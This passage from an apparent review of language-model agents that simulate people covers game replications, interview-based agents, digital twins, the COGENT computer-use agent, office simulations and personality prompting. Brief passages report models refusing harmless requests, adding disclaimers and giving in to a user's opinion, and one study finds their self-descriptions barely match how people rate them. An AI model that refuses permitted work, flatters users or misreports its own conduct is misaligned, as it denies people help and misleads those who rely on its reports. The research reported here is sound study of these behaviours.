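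The second prediction is that contributions will rise if players can talk before each round. In the ostracism version, discussion raised the agents' average contribution from 35.8 to 38.2 points, which was still below the 42.9 points that people contributed without discussion. The predicted figures are therefore too low for real people, but the prediction could still be right about the direction of the change.

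Vezhnevets and colleagues rank agreement with new data on human behaviour as the strongest evidence for such simulations, provided that the data could not have influenced the model's training or the agents' design. They rank agreement with existing theory lower. They also recommend comparing different agents and checking that results survive changes in wording, but these checks cannot replace a test on new data. The two replications compare several agents with real results, but those results guided the choice of components and may have been in GPT-4o's training data. A successful test of the predictions on people would be much stronger evidence.

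In *General Social Agents* (2025), researchers report that they started with prompts based on economic theory and selected those that best reproduced existing experiments. They then ran new games with people. The language model predicted the new results far better with the selected prompts than without them.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, took the same approach to descriptions of people. Cross is one of the paper's authors. As in the earlier work, they added one element at a time and kept it if the simulation improved, but they then tested the result on new participants playing under different rules. In public goods games, the most useful element was how sharply a person cuts their contributions after others have free-ridden. The scores below compare the full range of human and simulated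 outcomes. Zero stands for an uninformed guess, and 100 for the agreement expected between two groups of people:

| Game | No description | Best single element | All elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining over chips | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Choosing a number to earn a bonus | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

Agents given one well-chosen element did at least as well as those given a full description, which supports the preference for simple agents. The human data came from three separate studies whose public versions appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the results. But each description also included evidence from a real player's behaviour, such as a sequence of contributions. The agents may have done better because they had an example to imitate, not because the named trait causes the behaviour. When Na and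 colleagues used descriptions from one kind of game to simulate another, the results were uneven and sometimes worse than with no description.

### Averages, individuals and groups

Agents can match a human group's average without reproducing the variation within the group. In the gossip version of the public goods game, people contributed 29.8 points on average and Cross's agents with the strategy prompt contributed 30.4, but the standard deviation was 16.5 points for people and only 4.3 for the agents. Some people must have given very little and others a lot, whereas most of the agents were close to the average.

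This difference may explain why the agents' contributions stayed flat in the gossip version while people's fell. People often cut their contributions after meeting a free-rider, and gossip about free-riders is useful only if there are some. In a group where everyone contributes about half, nobody has much reason to gossip or to cut their contributions.

Agents that seem accurate one at a time may still form an unrealistic group. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that interaction can magnify small errors in individual agents, or hide them by making the agents more alike. For example, if each agent is slightly too agreeable, a town of them may reach a consensus that real residents would not. Comparing agents with the individuals they represent is useful, but it can't replace comparing the simulated group with the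 real one.

Taillandier and colleagues consider language-model agents suitable for games, and for exploring ideas only if the patterns persist when the prompts are reworded and the model is changed. They would use a language model in research into causes only for limited tasks inside a simulation whose other rules are explicit. *Psychologically-Valid Generative Agents*, a proposal for simulating behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, takes a similar approach by combining language models with ACT-R models fitted to data. ACT-R's memory equations give definite predictions, so new data can show that a fitted model is wrong. This is much harder to show for a prompt that has no fixed interpretation.

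Such a combination would still need testing as a whole. Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulation makes a language model seem credible even though nobody has properly checked the model's behaviour. For instance, an ACT-R model might correctly predict what a person remembers about an infection rate, while the language model wrongly predicts what the person does about it.

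## Comparisons with the recorded answers and actions of individuals

The agents in the two replications did not represent specific people, so researchers could compare them with people only as a group. In a stricter test, researchers build each agent from what one person has said or done and check it against other things the same person said or did. Even an excellent agent would not match every answer, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice.

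### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran such a test with 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer that used a script other researchers had written for a different project, so nobody had chosen the questions to suit the test. The interviewer also generated follow-up questions, using a module called reflection that kept short notes on the participant. The prompt for each follow-up contained these notes and only the latest part of the conversation.

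Afterwards the participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money, including the public goods game. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The agents have far fewer parts than Smallville's. In the current version of the analysis, code puts the whole transcript into a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5, along with up to four questions and an instruction to answer exactly as this person would. A transcript contains about 6,500 of the participant's words, so the program doesn't need to select passages from it. Park and colleagues compared agents whose prompts differed only in the information about the person. The demographic agents got the person's age, gender, race and politics, and the persona agents got a paragraph the person had written about themselves.

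| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted exactly | Average error, personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error, games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or the average | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic agent | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Persona agent | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview agent | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Agent with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
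| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the survey, the persona agents did no better than always giving the most common answer. This is a poor result for the standard way of giving an agent a personality, especially since the participants had described themselves. The interview was much more useful than these self-descriptions.

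The first analysis, with GPT-4o, became known for a different figure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) quotes it: the agents replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people replicated their own. For the newer interview agents, the same calculation gives 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%. But always giving the most common answer would score 75% on this scale, and guessing at random 44%. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the demographic agents and the participants' own consistency the interview covers:

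(69.4 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) ≈ 47%.

With the survey answers added, this rises to 65%.

In the interview, participants directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions, and for about four in ten they said something from which the model could infer the answer. For example, a participant who is studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had already removed 27 survey questions that were worded nearly the same as interview questions.

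After the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, the agents still predicted 67.1% of the answers correctly. With a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but not the participant's way of talking, they predicted 68.7%. So a few dozen facts about a person may account for most of the agents' accuracy.

The GPT-4o agents also had an expert reflection module, which the Opus agents lack. The model first commented on the transcript in the role of experts such as a psychologist or a political scientist, and later prompts included these comments. In a follow-up with 50 participants, GPT-4o scored 66% without this step, while the original agents had scored 67% with it. The two runs used different releases of GPT-4o, which may also have affected the scores, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the step mattered.

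No kind of information about a person helped the agents predict that person's choices in the games. The interview agents' average error matched that of a program that predicts the average choice for everybody. Park and colleagues suggest that people describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This is a serious limit because the games were the part of the test closest to recording what people did.

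### Digital twins and two kinds of correlation

A digital twin is an agent meant to answer as one particular person would. The *Twin-2K-500* dataset contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, and anyone can use it to build twins of them. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the first twins reached an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 of people's own consistency, which looks similar to the interview result.

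Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how they felt about hiring algorithms and whether they would share a piece of misinformation. Each twin's prompt contained all of the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters. Accuracy here means

1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale,

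so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, gets 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation in the last column shows whether the people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too:

| What the prompt contains | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
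| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from some 500 answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, but their answers correlated better with those of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Both pairs are wrong by one point per person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

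Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, partly because they calculate them differently. They take one person at a time and correlate that person's answers with the agent's across questions. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate across people. Suppose that Alice and Bob rate three things from 1 to 7, and that their agents both give the same generic answers:

| | Alice | Bob | Both agents |
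|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of family | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Trust in strangers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Belief in astrology | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Across the three questions, the correlation is 0.95 for Alice and 0.99 for Bob, because nearly everyone cares more about family than about astrology. But the agents give the same answers for both people, so they contain no information about how Alice differs from Bob. Peng and colleagues count the correlation across people as zero in such a case.

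Park and colleagues' supplement shows how much the correlation between agents' and people's answers depends on whether it is calculated within each person or across people. For the GPT-4o interview agents, the correlation for personality traits was about 0.63 within each person but 0.48 across people. For the games, it was about 0.31 within each person and only 0.09 across people. The correlation across people is the relevant one for someone who wants to know which of two people is more likely to cooperate.

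The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, since the interview agents also predicted more survey answers exactly than the demographic agents did. The kind of question probably matters too. Park and colleagues removed only the question they were predicting from the survey agents' prompts, so an agent could be asked about sex before marriage while its prompt contained the person's view of sex between teenagers. When they removed the whole block of related questions in an early test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 60.2%. The new studies by Peng and colleagues were often less closely related to anything in the twins' prompts. *Synthetic Personalities* describes another 2026 benchmark, Psych-201, on which adding a persona to an ordinary chat model did not improve predictions about individuals either.

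Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found the same tendency towards generic answers in their demographic agents, but not in the agents with both interview and survey answers. These agents agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with an uninformed model on 64%. Enough relevant information can therefore outweigh the model's usual answer, at least on a survey about the topics the person has discussed.

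### COGENT, a simulated computer user

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent whose modules closely follow psychological theory against recordings of people using computers, which capture each click and keystroke. Engineers usually want an agent that operates a computer to finish the task, but Chi and colleagues want theirs to act as a person would, even if it takes a detour or fails to finish.

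The design has two main sources. In 1986 the psychologist Donald Norman described using a machine as a cycle, in which a person forms an intention, carries out an action, and then perceives, interprets and evaluates what happened. From ACT-R, Chi and colleagues took the idea of specialised processes that exchange information only through explicit records. The result has five modules:

| Module | What it does |
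|---|---|
| Observation | Takes a screenshot |
| Cognition | Selects what the user notices, recalls stored facts and procedures, and describes the situation in a sentence or two |
| Control | Judges whether the task is finished, updates states such as frustration, and sets an intention or decides to rest, ask for help or give up |
| Action Reasoning | Proposes actions based on remembered procedures, visible controls or guesswork, and selects one |
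| Execution | Finds the target on the screen and moves the mouse or presses the keys |

The modules share a memory, a description of the current situation and a list of the user's traits and states. After the perception step, code hides the parts of the screenshot that the user hasn't noticed. Only Execution receives the full image again, and code checks that it carries out the action already chosen. An unnoticed button therefore can't influence the decision. Because a missing arrow blocks some information, the diagram resembles a psychologist's more than most prompted agents' diagrams do.

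Chi and colleagues demonstrate the design with pairs of runs that differ in one setting. An agent with an empty memory needed six attempts to open the file manager from an unfamiliar row of icons. With facts about the icons and a procedure for opening the file manager stored in memory, the agent succeeded on the first click. An agent with high initial frustration asked for help after failing once to open a report, while one with low frustration tried again and succeeded. Each demonstration is a single pair chosen during development, so it shows that changing a setting can change behaviour, but not how often it does.

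The main test uses 1,208 actions that people took during 100 computer tasks. At each step the agent receives the screenshot and some recent context and predicts what the person did next. The program then shows it the screen that followed the person's real action, so one wrong prediction doesn't lead to others. COGENT predicted 59.8% of the actions exactly. GPT-5.4, the model it runs on, predicted 52.2% when told to do the task and 53.7% when told to act as a human user. COGENT's gain over the second prompt was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.2).

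This is good evidence that the whole system predicts human actions better than a simple prompt does, but weaker evidence that it captures individuals. The agents got the same general description of how the recordings were made and no facts about the person recorded. Often there is also only one sensible next action. Chi and colleagues looked separately at 82 steps for which they had listed several workable actions. Among valid predictions, COGENT's matched the person's choice 32.0% of the time and those of the model acting as a user matched it 29.8% of the time, a difference well within the range of chance.

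### The same number of calls

COGENT calls the language model at several stages for each action, whereas the simple agents usually need two calls, an initial request and a second that supplies the screenshot. Extra calls can help even when they have no psychological content. Suppose a model choosing between two options matches a person's choice in 60% of calls. If the calls were independent, the majority of five would match it 68% of the time. Calls to the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but an experimenter still has to rule out the effect of extra calls before crediting the modules.

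Chi and colleagues therefore built a baseline that makes five calls with the prompt for acting as a user and takes a majority vote. They report it only for their second test, so extra calls could still account for some of the 6 points in the first. In the second test, agents carried out 43 Windows tasks themselves, and the researchers compared the agents' actions with 339 recordings of people completing the same tasks.

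They sorted all actions into eight types, such as clicks, scrolls and text entry, and measured two distances. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each type's share of the actions, from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. The sequence distance is the number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the agent's sequence into the person's, divided by the length compared. For example, "click, type, click, scroll" and "click, click, click, scroll" differ by one replacement in four actions, or 0.25.

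| Agent | Distance in the mix of actions | Distance in their sequence | Sequence distance relative to that between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 0.272 | 0.511 | 2.02 |
| Model acting as a user | 0.418 | 0.612 | 2.15 |
| The same, with five calls and a vote | 0.389 | 0.532 | 1.89 |

COGENT's mix of actions was significantly closer to people's than the voting baseline's was, but its sequences of actions were not. Voting alone achieved about four-fifths of COGENT's improvement in the sequences, but only a fifth of its improvement in the mix. The modules therefore seem to make the mix of actions more human than extra calls alone do, but not the order.

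The last column divides each agent's distance from people by the distance between two people doing the same task. On this measure, all three agents differed from people about twice as much as people differed from one another, and COGENT did not differ significantly from the simple agents. The ratio gives most weight to tasks that people do in nearly the same way. Dividing the overall averages instead gives about 1.5 for COGENT (0.511 / 0.344). Neither version reflects what the agents clicked on, because clicks on the right and the wrong button count as the same type.

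### Removing parts of COGENT

Chi and colleagues also changed one process at a time and repeated the prediction test five times for each version:

| Version | Actions predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Full COGENT, in this experiment | 57.3% |
| Reasoning has access to the whole screen | 58.3% |
| No memory carried from one step to the next | 56.9% |
| No intermediate intentions | 58.7% |
| Proposals based only on visible controls | 53.1% |
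| No check on whether the last action worked | 53.6% |

Only the last two versions differed significantly from the full one. The restriction to visible controls hurt performance mainly by producing invalid outputs, and it made no difference where neither version had a technical error. The check on the previous action did improve predictions, and nearly half of the correct predictions lost without it concerned whether the person would stop. This check corresponds to the part of Norman's cycle in which people evaluate what they have done.

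The memory edit removed little more than the agent's own notes from previous steps, so the result doesn't show that a well-stocked memory is useless. Even the full version in this experiment had an empty long-term memory, with retrieval and the updating of emotional states switched off. Every version also received up to two earlier screenshots with the actions that people took.

A third comparison tested the agent's reported states. In the SENSE-42 data set, 42 people repeatedly rated seven states, including effort, frustration and sleepiness, while working through computer tasks. Chi and colleagues had one simulated user do 55 such tasks and calculated how strongly each pair of states rose and fell together. The 21 pairs ranked in much the same order as in the human data, with a rank correlation of 0.860, but the strength of individual relationships was often far from the human values.

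This may have less to do with the simulated user's experience than with the wording, since a language model has learned that demanding tasks take effort and would rate them accordingly whatever happened on the screen. The link to behaviour is a better test. People under time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, but the simulated user showed no reliable relationship, and its estimate had the opposite sign. People who reported more effort made more decisions per unit of scored work. The simulated user's estimate had the same sign but was also compatible with zero. Both estimates are very imprecise because there was only one simulated user, so they neither confirm the human pattern nor rule it out.

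### Knowledge outside the memory store

COGENT predicted 57% of people's actions with nothing in its long-term memory. A simulated beginner with an empty memory still has all the knowledge in the model's weights, so it may recognise a common icon or work out a keyboard shortcut that a real beginner might not.

In experiments, an agent may succeed without using the memory its designer provided, and deleting a memory may change nothing because the model's weights contain the same fact. Chi and colleagues propose testing agents on unfamiliar interfaces. If the icons and their functions were invented for the experiment, an agent could know them only from its memory store or by trying them out.

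Such knowledge can make a digital twin answer differently from the person it simulates. The twins tended to get every question with a correct answer right, even though their prompts included the person's results on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Peng and colleagues also tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one. As with GPT-4o and the group experiments, the training text probably contained the published result.

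### A week in an office

Longer stretches of activity are harder to test because few recordings follow the same people for days. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a shared office for a working week with 11 cameras. Five people were there often enough to simulate, each for about seven hours a day on roughly four days. Annotators marked when each person was using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone or out of the room.

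The simulated workers have modules for perception, memory, planning and action, adapted partly from Smallville's. The researchers kept these modules and varied the information behind the agents' choices. One version got only a name and pronouns. Others got a persona written by the real worker, a persona with habits inferred from the recordings, or a persona with two complete recorded days as examples. In the statistical version, code, not the language model, drew the next activity from tables of how often the worker did each thing at that time of day and what they usually did after their current activity. A hybrid version combined these tables with the model's own proposals.

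| Agent's information | Error in time spent on each activity | Changes of activity per day | Variation between one person's days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 14 | 0.058 |
| Persona written by the person | 0.24 | 16 | 0.043 |
| Persona with inferred habits | 0.19 | 12 | 0.064 |
| Persona with two example days | 0.22 | 13 | 0.044 |
| Persona with statistical tables | 0.010 | 65 | 0.018 |
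| Hybrid | 0.010 | 59 | 0.026 |
| Real people | | 27 | 0.097 |

The personas made little difference, and the one that people had written about themselves did no better overall than just a name. The tables produced almost exactly the right amount of time for each activity, partly because Cheng and colleagues calculated them from the same days they used for the comparison. But the agents with tables changed activity more than twice as often as real people, and their days were more alike. The tables show what usually follows an activity such as a coffee break, but they don't account for how many breaks the person has already taken.

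A study of five people in one office can't establish how well such agents work in general, but it does show how easily an average hides errors about individuals. On all 13 measures of how activities were distributed, the agents looked more accurate when the researchers combined the data for the five people before comparing. If one simulated worker spends too long in conversation and another too little, the office total can still be realistic.

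## Tests of personality prompts

The office workers' descriptions of themselves, in their own words, did little to make their agents behave like them. Many designers instead use terms from personality psychology, because these let them set a trait to a chosen level and check the result with a standard questionnaire.

### Adjectives with intensity words

Most of these designers use the Big Five, a description of personality in terms of five broad traits. It rests on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that everyday language has words for the most important differences between people. When psychologists analysed how people rate one another on long lists of adjectives, the adjectives fell into five groups:

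| Trait | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | silent, timid | talkative, bold |
| Agreeableness | distrustful, stingy | trustful, generous |
| Conscientiousness | messy, lazy | orderly, hardworking |
| Neuroticism | easygoing, calm | anxious, angry |
| Openness | unimaginative, predictable | imaginative, spontaneous |

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, turned such a list into a method for writing personas. They collected 104 adjectives and combined them with intensity words to get nine levels of each trait, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative". At level 8 of agreeableness, a prompt for Alice might be:

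```
For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description:
"I am a retired nurse. I live near a pharmacy. I'm very trustful, very
honest, very kind, very generous, very cooperative, very humble and
very sympathetic."
Thinking about the statement "I value cooperation over competition",
rate how well it describes you, from 1 (very inaccurate) to
5 (very accurate):
```

The description is the personality module. The statement comes from a questionnaire, and a designer can replace it with any other task, such as deciding what to do about the apple.

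Some designers instead list trait scores in a profile, next to the character's age and job. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) uses sentences that GPT-4 wrote about a trait. Biographies range from one-paragraph cards to life stories with hundreds of attributes, according to Tang and Guo. A designer can also build the persona from questionnaire items, but *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) warns that using questionnaires both to create a trait and to test for it may bias the result.

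### Reliable answers

A questionnaire is reliable if its items give consistent results. People who agree that they value cooperation should also tend to agree with the other items about agreeableness. Psychologists often measure this with Cronbach's alpha. If the answers to all items vary equally, it is

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄),

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Values above 0.9 count as excellent. But the main questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues used has 60 items per trait, and with that many, an average correlation of only 0.1 already gives an alpha of 0.87.

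Validity is harder to establish, because a valid questionnaire has to measure the traits it is meant to measure. Its agreeableness score, for example, should correlate strongly with the agreeableness score from another questionnaire, and less strongly with that questionnaire's scores for other traits. It should also relate to behavior as it does in people, who tend to be less aggressive if they are more agreeable.

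These methods require a sample of people, and a language model isn't one. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with different wordings of the instructions and answer options. This produced 1,250 versions of the prompt, which they treated as 1,250 respondents. Each item went into a separate prompt, so no answer could influence another. They tested 18 models, five of which appear here:

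| Model | Alpha for the five traits | Correlation between two questionnaires, same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Llama 2 70B only continues text, while Llama 2-Chat had further training to follow instructions. Without that training, the answers were close to noise.

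The researchers then added the trait adjectives. In eleven of twelve models, the scores followed the nine prompted levels closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Going from the lowest to the highest level moved Flan-PaLM 540B's scores by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, but Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78. Setting all five traits at once worked less well, and even the best models' scores moved by about 2.5 points or a little more.

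Because one questionnaire can't validate another if both share the same faults, Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts with the same personality prompts. They then used separate software to estimate personality from the posts. The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

This doesn't mean the questionnaire works better for models than for people. The prompts covered the whole range from "extremely low" to "extremely high", which raises a correlation, and each profile's posts and answers came from the same adjectives. A model told it is "extremely anxious" will probably agree that it worries and also write about worrying. The experiment shows that the adjectives affect posts as well as questionnaire answers, but a post is still a kind of self-description.

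*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. It has the same three main conclusions: some models' scores are reliable and valid under particular prompts, larger and instruction-tuned models do better, and prompts can shape the personality in a model's text. The new abstract adds that a model's style of responding can "mimic" human traits. Serapio-García used the same word in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge.

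Other results are more mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* reports that a personality prompt raised Mixtral's extraversion from 2.14 to 5, the maximum score. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), reliability exceeded 0.85, but no model consistently separated high from low levels of all five traits. *FATE-5* (2026) adds that scores can change with the wording and answer format, and that models may have seen the questionnaires in training.

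### Questionnaire answers and conduct

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks that psychologists use with people. In one task, the model is told that some of 32 cards bring a reward and others a penalty, and it chooses how many to turn over. In another, it responds to a moral dilemma, then gets the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it changes its answer to agree. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

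Across 12 instruction-tuned models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the largest Qwen model, 82% of links went in the human direction.

Han and colleagues then prompted the models with an agreeable persona and tested whether the results showed which prompts contained it. The persona was easy to detect from the questionnaire. In one comparison, each standard deviation of extra agreeableness on the questionnaire multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while each standard deviation of extra conformity in the dilemmas multiplied them by 1.03. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on how many cards the models turned over.

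A standard questionnaire may cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The models, which had no personas, answered each item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, all with an alpha of at least 0.93. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

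The questionnaire was highly reliable but clearly not valid, since the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Only wordiness came close to matching, at 0.40, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model in these comparisons, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

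In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared what models predict about characters with how they then play them. Each of 50 personas had a random level of every Big Five trait, along with an age, a political view and other attributes. The model first predicted how much money people with a given attribute would send in a trust game, then played each persona in the game.

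All three models ranked the levels of openness correctly but greatly overestimated how much the trait would matter. The share of the variation in payments that they attributed to openness was 54 to 56 percentage points higher than its actual share when they played. A model can therefore correctly describe what a trait is supposed to do without the trait having that much influence on its decisions.

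Adding the model's own predictions to the prompt improved the match between predicted and actual order for two Llama models, from 0.50 to 0.80 and from 0.40 to 1.00, but removed it for Gemma 2. Adding slightly altered predictions worked poorly for all three models, which is a problem for researchers who want agents to follow a particular theory of personality. In games of up to six rounds, the models' forecasts of their own payments mostly became less accurate the further ahead they looked.

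Personas can still affect conduct. Adding them gave Cross's agents the variation in punishment they had lacked, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports effects of Big Five prompts on ability and safety. The effect seems to be strongest when the prompt nearly names the behaviour. For example, "cooperative" almost describes a decision in a public goods game, but it has little to do with changing one's mind about a moral dilemma.

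### Questions about a particular behaviour

Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Han's group raised this objection to its own work in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the Big Five with questions about one action in one setting, based on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. The model rates whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether it is cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

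They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. In some runs the questions and the task were in the same conversation, and in others they were separate:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Turning over cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | No reliable change |

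With Big Five questions, no correlation for these tasks exceeded 0.07, even in the same conversation, so the questionnaire partly caused the earlier failure. But the better result mostly depended on the answers still being in the prompt when the model began the task. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues note that a model asked to evaluate a way of behaving tends to adopt it.

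Personas made the self-descriptions more stable across conversations, but didn't restore the link between self-description and behaviour in any model that had lost it. This is the most important result for someone building an agent, because an agent usually acts without having just filled in a questionnaire.

A fourth task, on social bias, had a correlation of −0.59, meaning that models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, since people who try to suppress a bias can also show more of it. This scoring is generous, because the other three tasks count as agreement only if the correlation is positive.

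The objection about single actions still has force against all these experiments, because they relate traits to one task at a time. Suppose that a trait correlates at r with each of n behaviours, and that the behaviours have nothing else in common. Its correlation with their average is then

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²).

If a trait correlates 0.20 with each of 25 behaviours that are otherwise unrelated, it correlates 0.71 with their average. A personality prompt could therefore have a small effect in every situation that no single task would reveal. None of these experiments tested for such an effect across dozens of situations.

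### Inferring a trait and writing one down

*Personality testing of large language models* quotes a definition of personality as an enduring characteristic "inferred from a pattern of behaviours, attitudes, feelings, and habits". A psychologist who calls a real nurse agreeable has inferred this from what she does in many places over several years, or from her own summary of it. Alice's designer instead starts with the trait, writing "very cooperative" in her description, and the model then agrees that she values cooperation over competition. That answer is evidence that the model can read the description, but not that Alice has an enduring pattern of behaviour.

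*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* uses "personality expression" for regularities in a model's output and reserves "personality" for lasting internal dispositions. But a lasting disposition need not be inside the network. If a program pasted the same personality description into every prompt, and this reliably made an agent considerate in situations the description doesn't mention, the program as a whole would have something like a trait. The experiments so far give little evidence that such descriptions reliably affect behavior in situations they don't mention.

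A person can also be consistent while acting differently in different situations. The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda described personality as a set of if–then patterns. A nurse may be patient with strangers and short with her brother, and remain so for decades. A list of adjectives can't express such a pattern, and Tang and Guo object that the program puts the same description in the prompt for a job interview and a family dinner.

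People with different personalities may also do the same thing for different reasons. Lan (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, built a module outside the language model that stores traits and moods as numbers and uses them to score possible actions. Changing the traits changed the scores, but the final choice was often the same. A personality module that seems to have no effect may therefore still influence how an agent rates its options, and researchers can check this if they can inspect the scores. They can't do so in an ordinary prompted agent, so they can't tell whether a trait that never changes a choice has any effect.

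### Long conversations and stereotypes

Serapio-García and colleagues gave the model one item at a time, so their test could not show whether its personality would drift over a long conversation. A 40-word personality description may make up half of a short questionnaire prompt, but only 0.4% of the text after 200 remarks of 50 words each. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of personas often weakened over long interactions.

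A program can paste the personality description in again before every reply, but the rest of the conversation is also evidence about the character. If Alice has snapped at Bob twice, the most likely continuation may be that she snaps at him again, whatever her description says. In Smallville, Isabella picked up an interest in literature from other agents' suggestions in much the same way.

Some change in an agent is acceptable, since people change too. Lan notes that if an agent becomes more cautious after someone repeatedly lets it down, it may have learned about that person, changed its relationship with them or become a more cautious character. Only the last is a change of personality. An experimenter could distinguish them by testing how the agent treats a stranger. Over 48 simulated histories, Lan compared agents that updated their traits with agents that only gained memories. Updating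 the traits led to further changes in how the agents planned their responsibilities.

The opposite problem is a character who shows nothing but the trait. The most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's posts for extremely high neuroticism included "hate", "depressed" and "stressed", whereas real anxious people presumably also post about everyday things. The word "extremely" invites some exaggeration, but Mixtral scored a perfect 5 for extraversion, which requires the most extraverted answer to every item, and few people would answer that way.

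Prompting a model for one trait can also produce unrelated characteristics. When prompted for extremely low openness, Flan-PaLM wrote posts containing conservative political views. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect a bias in the training data, but their adjectives for low openness include "socially conservative", so the prompt may have introduced the politics directly. Tang and Guo argue that models fall back on stereotypes when a persona has no relevant experiences. But their truck-driver persona used a simile about a fence post with or without a full set of memories, which suggests that adding experiences doesn't always help.

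### When frustration counts

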